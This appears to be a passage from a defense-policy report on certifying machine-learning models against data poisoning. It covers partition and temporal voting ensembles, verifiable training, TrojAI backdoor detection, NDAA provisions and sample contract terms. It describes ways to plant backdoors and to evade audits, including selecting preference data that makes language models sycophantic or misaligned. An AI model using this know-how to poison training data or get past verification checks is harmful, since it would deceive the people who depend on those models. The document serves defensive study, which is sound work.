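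The attack was less effective on color photographs. Barash and colleagues trained three larger networks on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and removed at most 50 of them. The attacker, who did not know which network the victim used, succeeded 14% to 25% of the time.

Inspecting the delivered data would not reveal these attacks, since every remaining sample is genuine and correctly labeled. Barash and colleagues note that a buyer who knows the dataset's expected size may notice that samples are missing. A curator could avoid this by replacing them with other genuine samples.

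Selecting training data can also change a language model's general behavior. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) developed a method that uses a second language model to select existing preference comparisons that together are meant to instill a chosen trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied this method to a public collection, selecting 25,000 of 740,000 comparisons. Several models became more sycophantic or more misaligned after training on the selected comparisons than on a random subset. The paper also presents SALVE, a tool that detected these traits in the selected data.

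Sample-level certificates cover omissions because the symmetric difference includes deletions, so a radius of 20 would cover the 20 missing digits. But a hostile selection of 25,000 comparisons could differ from an honest one by up to 50,000 insertions and deletions, far more than any radius researchers have certified. Under a supplier-level certificate, the same selection counts as one compromised supplier, as long as the curator handled only that supplier's data.

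A curator who selects from all five suppliers' deliveries can change all five votes. To prevent this, the buyer could have each supplier select its own samples, or do the selection itself with a fixed rule that looks at one sample at a time, such as keeping every image above a certain resolution. Under such a rule, a supplier's tampering can't affect which of the other suppliers' samples the buyer keeps. Levine and Feizi likewise require that the hash used to assign a sample to a partition depend only on that sample.

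### Limiting how long an attacker can act

A buyer with only one supplier may be able to have models vote by month instead of by supplier. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) measure an attack by its duration, the time from its first poisoned sample to its last, and its earliness, how long before the end of data collection it began. They place no limit on the number of poisoned samples. Their method, Temporal Aggregation, trains a new base model in each period, such as every month, and has the most recent models vote.

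If each base model trains on one month's data, an attack that lasts three months can affect at most three models. Suppose 24 monthly models vote 20–4 for "truck", and "truck" wins ties. An attacker would have to change nine votes to overturn the result, so no attack lasting eight months or less could do so. If each model trained on the latest three months of data instead, an eight-month attack could affect ten models, and the certificate would cover only attacks of up to six months.

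Wang and Feizi tested the method on sorting 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, they could certify what they call a sizable share of the headlines against attacks that lasted as long as six to nine months, or that began as early as eight to 11 months before data collection ended. The task was difficult even without poisoning, and a single model trained on the latest month was right only 54.09% of the time. All the base models used the same pre-trained language model, RoBERTa, so the certificate holds only if RoBERTa is clean.

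Older models' votes are useful only if the subject changes slowly. For world news, a single model was 59.00% accurate when trained on the latest month and 25.56% accurate when trained on the latest 12. For travel, training on 12 months instead of one raised accuracy from 52.30% to 62.26%. If an agency tracks newly introduced vehicles, its older models may vote for the wrong class, which would shrink the certificates.

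The guarantee depends on dates that the attacker cannot falsify. A supplier can write any date into its files, so the buyer should use the date it received each sample. The supplier could still hold back a clean image and deliver it later, but that counts as tampering in both months under the certificate. If the whole dataset arrives in a single delivery, all the samples have the same date and the method offers no protection.

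Temporal Aggregation is best suited to an honest supplier that an intruder has infiltrated for a limited time. The number of accounts or company names the intruder uses doesn't matter. The method is much less useful against a subcontractor that has been dishonest from the start. With 24 monthly models, no certificate can cover an attack longer than 12 months, and the Sequoia labeling contract runs for three years before any extension.

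## When the contractor trains the model

Voting by supplier or by month protects the buyer only if whoever trains the base models follows the procedure. A dishonest trainer could put the same bad photographs in all 50 partitions and change every vote, and the buyer could not detect this from the vote counts. The trainer may also be the company that supplied the data. What the contractor delivers then determines how much of a certificate still holds.

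### Data only

If the contractor delivers only data and the government trains the models, every certificate holds as stated. The government chooses the hash and the seeds and runs the training on its own machines. It still has to read any code that comes with the data, because a script that resizes images could also alter a few of them.

The government will rarely train from scratch, however, and partitioning does not protect against a fault in a pre-trained model that all the base models share. Suppose 50 base models start from a network whose developer gave it a backdoor, so that it treats soldiers wearing a certain patch as civilians. IARPA's *TrojAI* page warns that backdoors could persist when a developer adapts a published model to a new use. If this one does, a soldier with the patch may get 50 votes for "civilian" and a radius of 25. The certificate is correct, because changing 25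 training samples would not have changed the answer, but the backdoor came from the pre-trained network rather than from those samples.

A shared feature extractor creates the same problem even if its weights stay fixed during training. If the patch gives a soldier's photograph the features of a civilian's, every classifier that uses those features will probably misclassify it, even if the classifier's own partition is clean. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) demonstrated this kind of attack with classifiers that inherited a backdoor from their extractor.

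The buyer can limit the damage by using several pre-trained models. If five come from different developers and ten base models are built on each, one backdoored network controls ten of the 50 votes. A vote of 38 to 12 has a radius of 13 if the winner keeps ties, so it could withstand that network and three bad samples in other partitions. But the five developers may have trained on the same web pages, so one poisoned page could affect all five networks.

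### Data, code, seeds and weights

A contractor that trains the models can also deliver everything needed to repeat the training. In Deep Partition Aggregation, each base model depends only on its own partition, the training code and a random seed. The buyer can therefore retrain just one of the 50 base models and compare its weights with the delivered ones. If the contractor followed the procedure and the hardware gives repeatable results, the weights should match exactly.

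The buyer should first hash all the delivered samples to confirm each one's partition, which takes little computation. It then picks some partitions at random and retrains their base models. It must pick them after the contractor has handed over all the weights, because a contractor who knew which partitions the buyer would check could train only those honestly.

If the contractor trained b of the 50 base models dishonestly and the buyer reruns q of them, the chance of missing every dishonest one is

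C(50 − b, q) / C(50, q),

where C(n, q) is the number of ways to choose q items from n. With ten dishonest models and ten reruns, this is 8.3%.

| Dishonest base models | Chance that 5 reruns miss them all | 10 reruns | 20 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | 58% | 31% | 7% |
| 10 | 31% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 0.03% | Less than 0.001% |

The audit is poor at finding one or two dishonest models, but those can change only one or two votes, so the buyer can combine the audit with the certificate. Suppose ten reruns all match. If ten or more models were dishonest, the audit would have caught at least one about 92% of the time, so the buyer might assume that at most nine are dishonest and subtract nine from every radius. An answer with a radius of 15 would still be safe against six insertions or deletions in the data.

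Rerunning the training of ten of the 50 models takes a fifth of the compute needed to train the whole ensemble. For small image classifiers, the buyer could feasibly rerun all 50, which gives it the same assurance as training them itself.

A matching rerun shows only that the delivered data and code produce the delivered weights. If the contractor poisoned the data before delivery and then trained honestly, the rerun will reproduce the backdoor. It will also reproduce the effect of any hidden instruction in the code, so someone on the buyer's side has to read it. If the contractor could choose the seeds, it could have trained many times and delivered the run it liked best. Using the partition numbers as seeds, as Levine and Feizi do, removes that choice.

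### Why honest reruns may not match

Exact comparison is difficult when the buyer and the contractor use different hardware. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different graphics processors add in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example of a computation that produces 0 on an NVIDIA L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. These differences build up over many training steps. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) found that models trained on three types of processor diverged even with the same software, the same seed and settings meant to make results repeatable.

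The simplest solution is for the buyer to use the same type of processor and the same software as the contractor. Srivastava and colleagues developed a method for when the processors differ. The contractor calculates at higher precision than the model needs and rounds each intermediate result, which usually erases the differences between processors. Occasionally a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that one processor would round it up and another down, so the contractor records which way it rounded those values and the buyer rounds them the same way. Srivastava and colleagues used this method to reproduce training exactly across three NVIDIA processors for ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million.

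A judge can settle a dispute without repeating the whole training run. Both sides store a short fingerprint of the weights at regular checkpoints. If their final fingerprints differ, they compare those from the middle checkpoint, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With 1,024 checkpoints, about ten comparisons identify the interval where the two runs diverged, and the judge needs to rerun only that interval.

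An auditor can instead accept small differences between the contractor's training and a replay of it. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measure how much the training gradients differ between honest runs on different processors. They then replay randomly chosen stretches of the contractor's training and reject any whose gradients differ from the contractor's by more than that. They set the tolerance using ten types of processor, and the check wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest steps in the main tests.

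An attacker could hide inside the tolerance. Su and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the rule and pushed a language model, Qwen3-4B, toward chosen wrong answers as hard as the rule allowed. The attack changed 86% of the targeted answers without the check and none with it. Ordinary accuracy tests were of little use. In a separate experiment, the attacker succeeded on all ten targets while the model's accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points.

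Replaying 5% of the training added 14.3% to the total computation. But if the attacker tampers with only one stretch, a 5% audit misses it 95% of the time. To compensate, OVIG requires a deposit that the contractor loses if caught, and it assumes that the contractor wants to maximize its profit. In one example the deposit was $493, which may deter a company from cutting corners but would not deter a foreign intelligence service.

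### When the contractor keeps its data secret

A contractor may refuse to hand over data or code that it regards as trade secrets. It would then have to prove, without revealing them, that it followed the procedure. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes an early approach, proof of learning, in which the trainer saves checkpoints so that a verifier can rerun selected segments of training between them. Researchers have found ways to forge these proofs by exploiting the allowance for rounding differences.

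Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the proof of training data, which shows that a given dataset produced a given set of weights. One of their tests relies on the tendency of models to overfit briefly to samples they were just trained on. The test gives evidence that the trainer used a sample, but Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that it could not reliably detect extra samples the trainer had not declared. Undeclared samples are the main worry for a partition certificate, because its guarantee depends on each base model having been trained only on its own partition.

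In Liu and Sharma's system, a program on the trainer's computer records a fingerprint of the data and of the weights before and after every update. It signs each record and links it to the one before, so that nobody can later remove or replace one. The system also replays a random sample of updates, 1% in their tests, to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. They tested it while pre-training language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. At the largest size, training took at most 19% longer.

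Liu and Sharma report that detection is almost certain when the attacker spreads undeclared data evenly over the run, in the amounts that earlier research found sufficient for poisoning. Concentrating the poison in fewer updates would make it harder to catch. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, tampering with 250 updates goes undetected about 8% of the time, and tampering with 25 about 78%.

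The verifier also has to know the starting weights, and would not notice a backdoor already in them. The fast version also assumes that the trainer cannot modify or imitate the recording program, even though it runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma protect the program by making it hard to read, but a well-funded adversary might still break that protection.

Cryptographic proofs avoid this assumption. A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a computation was correct without seeing the secret data used in it. Proving training is much harder than proving a single prediction because training is long, often random, and each step depends on the last, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. One system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an older image network (Liang, Guo and colleagues, *zkLLMPoT*, 2026).

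Proofs of fine-tuning are more manageable. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated proofs for individual steps of LoRA fine-tuning on language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Verifying a proof took less than four seconds. Generating a proof for one training example took two to just over four minutes, plus another 2.6 to 9.2 minutes to lock in the values used. The tool-calling ensemble in the Targeted Partition Aggregation tests had 50,000 training examples. At the speed reported for the smallest *zkLoRA* model, with three billion parameters, proving one pass through those examples would take about 161 days on a single processor, although a contractor could split the work across several. The proofs do not cover the model's pre-training.

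Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero Knowledge Verification for Frontier AI Training Is Possible* (2026) that such proofs can extend to the largest models. Liang and colleagues consider proving every step impractical for language models with current techniques, and instead prove the finished model's test score. The contractor first locks in the weights, the auditor then picks the test data, and the contractor proves the model's score on them. The main operations took 131 seconds to prove for a 13-billion-parameter model. This method prevents a contractor from tuning the model to the test or submitting a different one. But it gives no information about the training, and it would reveal a backdoor only if the auditor's test data happened to contain the trigger.

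A buyer can also rely on hardware, since some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or change. The hardware signs a measurement of the software it loaded, and anyone can trace the signature back to the manufacturer, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used signed measurements to certify which data and program produced a model. They trained GPT-2 from scratch and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. Measuring the data added at most 5.6% to GPT-2's training time and 1.4% to Llama's, compared with training on the same protected machine without the measurements.

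This speed requires trusting Intel and NVIDIA. Chantasantitam and colleagues also leave out physical attacks on the hardware, which is a serious gap when the suspected contractor owns the building that houses the machine. Srivastava and colleagues point out that clients lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one processor. A contractor with older graphics processors can't protect the whole computation. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes keeping the random noise and the model updates inside a protected central processor and spot-checking the work of an unprotected graphics processor. A buyer could use this to check that a contractor added the noise that a privacy-based certificate depends on.

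The largest models in these tests were:

| Method | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | What the buyer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay (Srivastava and colleagues) | 23 million parameters | 117 million | The auditor |
| Approximate replay (Su and colleagues) | Not tested | 4 billion | Most of a panel of auditors, and the tolerance |
| Signed record (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion | Not tested | The recording program on the trainer's machine |
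| Cryptographic proof of each step (Liao and colleagues) | Not tested | 13 billion | The cryptography |
| Protected hardware (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | 124 million | 8 billion | Intel, NVIDIA and the machine's physical security |

The fine-tuning figures give the size of the whole model, although training often changed only a small part of it. In OVIG's main cost test, for instance, training changed 24.9 million parameters.

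None of these methods can show that the training data had not been poisoned. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes providers who choose or forge the dataset from its threat model, and says this is consistent with earlier work on proofs of training. A proof of training therefore replaces trust in the trainer, but the buyer still needs a poisoning certificate to limit what the data suppliers could have done. For a partition ensemble, the contractor would also have to supply a proof for every base model.

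### Weights alone

If the contractor delivers only weights, no poisoning certificate is valid. A single model has no votes to count, and 50 models wouldn't be enough either, because the contractor could have delivered 50 copies of one backdoored network. The copies would agree on every photograph, so each answer would get the maximum radius of 25.

The buyer can still inspect the finished model for signs of a backdoor. Nearly 60% of the defenses that Abad and colleagues reviewed work at this stage. They call it a worst case for defenders because the attack has already succeeded. The largest public test of such methods was IARPA's TrojAI program, in which teams submitted detectors and government testers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main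 approaches.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model on any input. It is fast and works best on smaller models when the buyer has a reference set of similar models for comparison. On large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the program, especially as the models grew.

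An analyst can also inspect a reconstructed trigger. Program researchers built a tool that uses image generators to make these patterns easier to recognize, and entered it in a 2024 competition on a network with 16 planted backdoors. Survey participants chose the right trigger from eight options 92% of the time for a picture of a clownfish and 82% for a smiley face. For a trigger that gave the whole image the texture of elephant skin, only 5% chose correctly, which is worse than guessing. This approach may suit an emblem such as the military patch, because an emblem is more like the clownfish than the elephant skin.

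### How well the detectors worked

Reese and colleagues measure detectors by the chance that they rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0. But that round included only backdoored models whose triggers each worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the same four detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about 0.5. In an earlier round on question answering, though, weaker backdoors typically lowered the score by less than 0.05.

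A saboteur could accept a less reliable backdoor in exchange for a better chance of avoiding detection. A trigger that hides a missile launcher in half of all images would still be useful to an adversary whose launchers appear in many images.

Detectors also tended to work best on the models of one round. In tests across three rounds of image classifiers, one team's detector did well on the round it was built for and poorly on the rounds before and after. Some later detectors generalized better. Most detectors could handle new model architectures but were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. A contractor chooses those settings, and the buyer may not know them. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team.

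In another experiment, testers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to recognize when a known backdoor was operating. The best probe for each backdoor had a median score of 0.993, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth of 32 layers. Probes did less well, with a mean of 0.865, when the planted response could appear anywhere after the trigger rather than immediately after it. The testers knew the triggers because they had planted them, but a buyer wouldn't know the triggers in a contractor's model.

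Backdoor detectors can raise alarms about models that nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often develop "natural trojans" by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut as if it had been planted. An alarm is therefore not evidence of sabotage, but it may still show the buyer a weakness that needs repair. A contractor who did plant a backdoor could also claim that the model had learned it by accident.

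Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas the program covered only partly or not at all. They describe large language models as an unsolved security problem because there are too many possible text triggers to search.

### Removing a backdoor

In its second phase, the program also tried to remove backdoors while keeping the model useful. One method, Selective Amnesia, retrains the model on clean images with random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor. The method then restores the normal task by training the model on a small set of correctly labeled images.

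The testers scored removal by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the backdoor's success removed) × (accuracy after repair / accuracy before repair).

Suppose a repair cuts a backdoor's success rate from 95% to 5% and lowers the model's accuracy from 90% to 85%. Its fidelity is 0.947 × 0.944 = 0.89, which is a high score, yet the trigger still works one time in 20. The tester also has to know the trigger to compute fidelity, so a buyer who does not know it can measure the loss of accuracy but not whether the repair worked.

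Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved and that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. In their one paragraph on certified mitigation, they observe that most methods rely on rules of thumb that a determined attacker can get around, and they point to adding noise during training as a way to obtain guarantees. A buyer who receives a finished model and has no means of retraining it cannot use that approach.

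### Certified detectors and the limits of inspection

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), short for certified backdoor detector, is a detector with guarantees for finished classifiers. The buyer adds random noise to a few clean images from different classes and records the model's answers. A backdoor tends to shift the answers for noisy images toward its target class. The buyer also trains some clean models for the same task and measures how strongly their answers lean toward any one class. The detector flags the contractor's model if its answers lean much more strongly than those of the clean models.

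The method has a proven limit on its false-alarm rate and a condition under which it is certain to catch a backdoor. The condition is easier to meet when the trigger changes an image only slightly and keeps working when noise is added. In one test, the triggers were random patterns that moved an image by a distance of at most 0.75 and worked more than 90% of the time. The guarantee covered 98% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 40% on Tiny-ImageNet.

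The guarantee covers only triggers that meet the condition, and a visible patch usually changes an image much more than the triggers in that test did. The buyer also needs enough clean labeled images from an independent source to train its own comparison models. A buyer with that much clean data might be able to train the whole model itself. A model that passes still has no certified radius for any of its answers.

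Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no practical inspection of the finished model will find. Reese and colleagues list defenses against cryptographically secure backdoors among the problems TrojAI left open.

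## Certificates in defense contracts and acceptance tests

A contractor will hand over training data, code and seeds only if its contract requires it to. US law now directs the Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War, to write security rules for AI contracts that address data poisoning. Neither that law nor the main guidance from the National Security Agency (NSA) and its allies requires or recommends a poisoning certificate, so a buyer that wants one has to write that requirement into the contract.

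### Sections 1512 and 1513

Congress enacted the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual defense policy law, on December 18, 2025. Section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of security standards for AI systems. The framework must cover supply-chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks", as well as insider threats and tampering.

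The standards apply to any AI system that DoD acquires and to every component involved in developing it. The law lists source code, model weights, details of the training methods, the data used in development, and the software used to evaluate the system. A buyer would need most of these to check a certificate, but section 1513 covers how contractors secure them and does not require contractors to hand them over.

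To bind contractors, the Secretary must amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which governs DoD contracts, "or take other similar action". The Secretary must also tailor the requirements narrowly to each contractor's work and weigh their benefits against any slowdown in AI development.

Section 1512 concerns DoD's own security practices. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), DoD had 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to put a department-wide AI security policy in place, and until August 31 to report to Congress on how well its current practices work. The policy must address model tampering and supply-chain attacks and set standards for testing and auditing systems against corruption. The Congressional Research Service's summary, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026),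 lists data poisoning under section 1512, but the term appears in the law only in section 1513.

### Whether the rules reach subcontractors

Section 1513 applies to a "covered entity", meaning one that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI technology under a contract or other agreement with DoD. Enabled Intelligence, which holds NGA's Sequoia labeling contract, probably qualifies, because NGA is part of DoD and the law treats data used in development, including labels, as part of the technology.

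Seekr works on NGA programs as Enabled Intelligence's subcontractor. The definition, read literally, excludes Seekr unless it has its own agreement with DoD, even if its labeling agents handle every image. The same is true of any annotation firm further down the subcontracting chain. An imagery vendor with a direct DoD contract might also argue that selling photographs is not developing AI.

DoD could close this gap by requiring each prime contractor to impose the same terms on its subcontractors, as a DFARS clause on protecting defense information already does in many cases. Section 1513 permits such a requirement but doesn't mandate it. In its guide to managing cybersecurity risk in AI systems, DoD (2025) similarly states that its organizations must hold suppliers to the same security standards as the organization using the system.

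The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency for the federal government, proposed a more explicit rule. Its March 2026 draft AI clause made contractors responsible for compliance by their subcontractors and commercial vendors, according to LexBlog. In October, Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA had issued a policy for immediate use, which incorporated some public comments on the proposal.

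### What has happened since

As of early December 2026, no policy, status update, report or DFARS amendment under either section appears to be public. DoD may still have met its deadlines, because the law requires it to send the update and the report to congressional committees but not to publish them. In July, *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) still treated the section 1513 framework as future work. In August, three weeks before the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the section 1512 report as still due.

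The framework could take years. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *CMMC for AI?* (2026) that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contractor rules. DoD must build the framework onto existing programs such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses contractors' cybersecurity. CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 NDAA, and DoD finalized it only in autumn 2025.

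CMMC is now in doubt as well. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the program's second phase, which was due to start in November, though contracts can still require companies to assess themselves. In September, officials were reviewing industry comments on how to change the program (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Self-assessment would be a weak way to enforce a standard on poisoning, because the company doing the assessment could be the one that poisoned the data.

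DoD's leaders have also put speed first. Basumallik and colleagues contrast section 1513 with a January 2026 memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth that includes the line "speed wins". Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*, written before enactment, describes section 866 of the same law as requiring DoD to reduce contract-specific cybersecurity rules and centralize approval of new ones. A program office might therefore need permission to add its own contract term on poisoning.

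Section 1533 may offer a better route. It requires a DoD team to produce a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess major systems by January 2028. That framework could include certified accuracy as a measure. However, Basumallik and colleagues note that a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year within DoD, so the team might never assess a targeting model with 40 users.

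Proposals now before Congress deal mainly with reporting. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. A fiscal 2027 draft from the House Armed Services Committee includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

### What official guidance asks for

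NSA worked with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK to write *AI Data Security* (2025), which gives detailed advice on poisoning. It recommends that organizations record where data came from, log every change in a signed ledger that nobody can rewrite, and use cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that reveal whether a file has changed.

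NSA urges buyers to consider requiring a "formal certification" from data and model providers, a signed statement that the provider's systems are free from known compromised data. A supplier that has never looked for poison could truthfully sign it. A poisoning certificate, by contrast, holds even if the data contain a limited amount of poison.

The part of NSA's advice closest to a certificate is its recommendation to combine several distinct models, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. But the recommendation sets no radius and doesn't require the models to train on separate data, so five different networks trained on the same poisoned images could satisfy it and all have the backdoor. NSA also lists formal verification among the checks to perform "when appropriate and possible", but doesn't specify what to verify.

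NSA also advises developers to remove outliers and near-duplicates and to normalize the data before training, which could invalidate a partition certificate. The certificate remains valid only if the trainer processes each partition separately or applies a fixed rule to each sample independently.

NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples when there are few of them. Experiments by Souly and colleagues cast doubt on this, because extra clean text did not dilute the poison enough to stop a backdoor.

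Allied agencies, including NSA and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, jointly released another guide, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. It recommends quarantining outside data until it passes tests, and listing a system's models and datasets in an "AI bill of materials". It also describes using an ensemble to detect poisoning, where the developer trains models on different datasets and investigates any whose answers differ sharply from the rest, but warns that this may cost too much for low-risk systems. The guide further recommends audit rights and releasing the parts and instructions needed to rebuild a model, both of which would help a buyer check a certificate.

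DoD's guide lists poisoned datasets among the threats in buying AI systems and advises program offices to put security standards into contracts. Its recommended safeguards include records of where the data came from, software scans, and tests under realistic, contested conditions.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is developing better tests of this kind through its SABER program. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million to assess autonomous ground and air systems that the military could deploy within one to three years. BAE will develop physical, cyber and electronic warfare techniques, along with attacks on the AI itself, to find weaknesses. DARPA officials warn that there is currently no way to assess deployed military AI for such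 vulnerabilities.

### What a usable contract term would state

According to the National Law Review, defense AI contracts have no separate set of rules and fall under existing ones, such as those on cybersecurity, data rights and supply chains. A contract term on poisoning would have to draw on all of these.

A contract's certification requirement should begin by defining the unit in which poisoning is counted. "Certified against ten poisoned samples" could mean ten insertions or deletions, ten altered images or ten label flips, and a contractor would naturally choose the reading that is easiest to meet.

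The contract term should set a minimum certified accuracy at the required radius. Otherwise, a system could meet a required radius of ten by certifying only one image in a thousand at that radius. The term should also set a minimum accuracy without poisoning and limit how much accuracy is lost compared with an ordinary model.

A contractor just below the threshold could pass by luck if the test set is small. If the measured certified accuracy is 70%, the margin of error is about four percentage points with 500 test images and just over one point with 5,000.

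The contract must state which data the certificate covers, including whether that is the data as the suppliers originally delivered it or the data left after curation. It should also name every pre-trained model that the certificate assumes is trustworthy. The government should compute the certificates itself, using test images that no supplier of the training data has handled.

Contracts need to state DoD's rights to the data and code explicitly. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that DoD usually seeks rights to the information it needs to operate and maintain equipment, but that these rights don't usually extend to upgrades. A contractor could argue that retraining on new images is an upgrade. Trope cites a 2006 report by Congress's auditors, which found that missing technical data rights had limited the military's plans for maintaining the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, among others.

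Retraining matters because every data update outdates the old certificates. With 50 partitions, adding 20 images changes at most 20 base models, but adding 1,000 will almost certainly change all of them. The radius also applies to the whole current dataset, not to each update. If a supplier slips in two bad images a month, the total reaches 12 in the sixth month and exceeds a radius of ten.

### A sample term

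A term for a model that classifies vehicles might read:

> The contractor shall deliver a classifier made of 50 base models, each trained on a separate partition of Training Set A (200,000 labeled images). On 5,000 government test images, at least 70% of answers shall be correct and certified against any ten insertions or deletions in Set A. At least 88% of answers shall be correct, whether certified or not. Accuracy shall be no more than five percentage points below that of a single model trained on all of Set A. The contractor shall deliver Set A, its labels, the training code, the seeds and all 50 base models, and shall grant the government the right to retrain them. The contractor shall name any pre-trained model it uses. The certificates do not cover that model's training data. The government shall assign the partitions, rerun the training of ten base models chosen after delivery, and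 compute all certificates. Within 30 days of any change to Set A, the contractor shall retrain the affected base models, and the government shall repeat the test.

These numbers would suit a task about as easy as recognizing traffic signs. On that task, Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 50 was 89% accurate and had a median radius of 20 insertions or deletions. The government would need to adjust the numbers after a trial on its own images.

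### Meeting the letter of the term

A contractor could comply with every line and still deliver a compromised model. For example, a subcontractor that labeled all of Set A might poison 400 images, or 0.2%, so that the model classifies missile launchers with a certain marking as trucks. Each partition would contain about eight of these images, and most of the base models might learn the backdoor. The model would pass the government's test because none of the test images would show the marking. In the field, a marked launcher might get 46 votes for "truck" and four for "launcher", which gives a radius of at least 20. The certificate would be correct, but the subcontractor would have made far more than ten changes.

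The contractor could also move most of the learning outside Set A. It might pre-train a network on two million of its own vehicle images, labeled by the same subcontractor, and then fit 50 small classifiers to the network's features. Because the classifiers share a capable network, they would agree on most images and have large certified radii. The contractor would have named the network, as the term requires, but the certificates would not cover the two million images used to train it. To prevent this, the government could supply the pre-trained network or require one from a developer with no connection to the suppliers of Set A.

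An overall percentage can hide failures on the vehicles that matter most. If 100 of the 5,000 test images show launchers, the contractor needs 3,500 certified correct answers (70 percent) and can get all of them from the other 4,900 images. Misclassifying every launcher would lower accuracy by only two points. The contract term should set a minimum certified accuracy for each important class, with enough test images to measure it.

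A contractor could also manipulate the accuracy comparison by training the single model badly, which would make the ensemble's loss of accuracy look small. The government should therefore train that model or specify how to train it. The renewal requirement applies only to changes in Set A, so a contractor could fine-tune the finished classifier on new images in a "Set B" and avoid a new test.

The sample term also does not cover how to use the certificates in the field. Up to 30% of the test answers may lack a certificate at ten changes, and an operator who sees only the winning class would not know which answers lack one. The contract should require the system to show the radius of every live answer and send answers with a radius below ten to an analyst.

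These amendments would make the term much harder to evade, but none would protect against the 400 poisoned labels. To cover those, the certificate would have to count compromised suppliers instead of samples, and the buyer would need several independent labeling firms.

### Certificates, provenance and attack testing

A certificate covers attacks within its radius that nobody has thought of, even if the supplier knows exactly how the defense works. Provenance records can't do this, because a signature proves only who delivered a label, and a dishonest annotator can sign a wrong one. The allied guide points out that hashes show only that data match what the source published, so they don't detect poison the source added. NSA also warns that some subtle edits look valid to human reviewers.

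A certificate also gives the buyer a number to test before paying. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) recommends that DoD set acceptable failure rates in its test plans before it evaluates an AI model. Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behavior and had other risks in mind, but the same plans could also set a minimum certified accuracy. Section 1513 requires the framework to include metrics of its effectiveness. Certified accuracy could be one of them, and few other measures of protection against poisoning hold for every attack of a given size.

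One argument for spending the money elsewhere is that the certificate covers only ten changes, or 0.005% of Set A, and an annotator could make more than that in minutes. The drawbacks, meanwhile, affect every image. If the system classifies 1,000 vehicles a day, losing five points of accuracy means about 50 more mistakes a day. Up to 300 answers a day might lack a certificate and need an analyst's review, which would take ten hours at two minutes each. The military would also have to run 50 base models wherever it uses the system.

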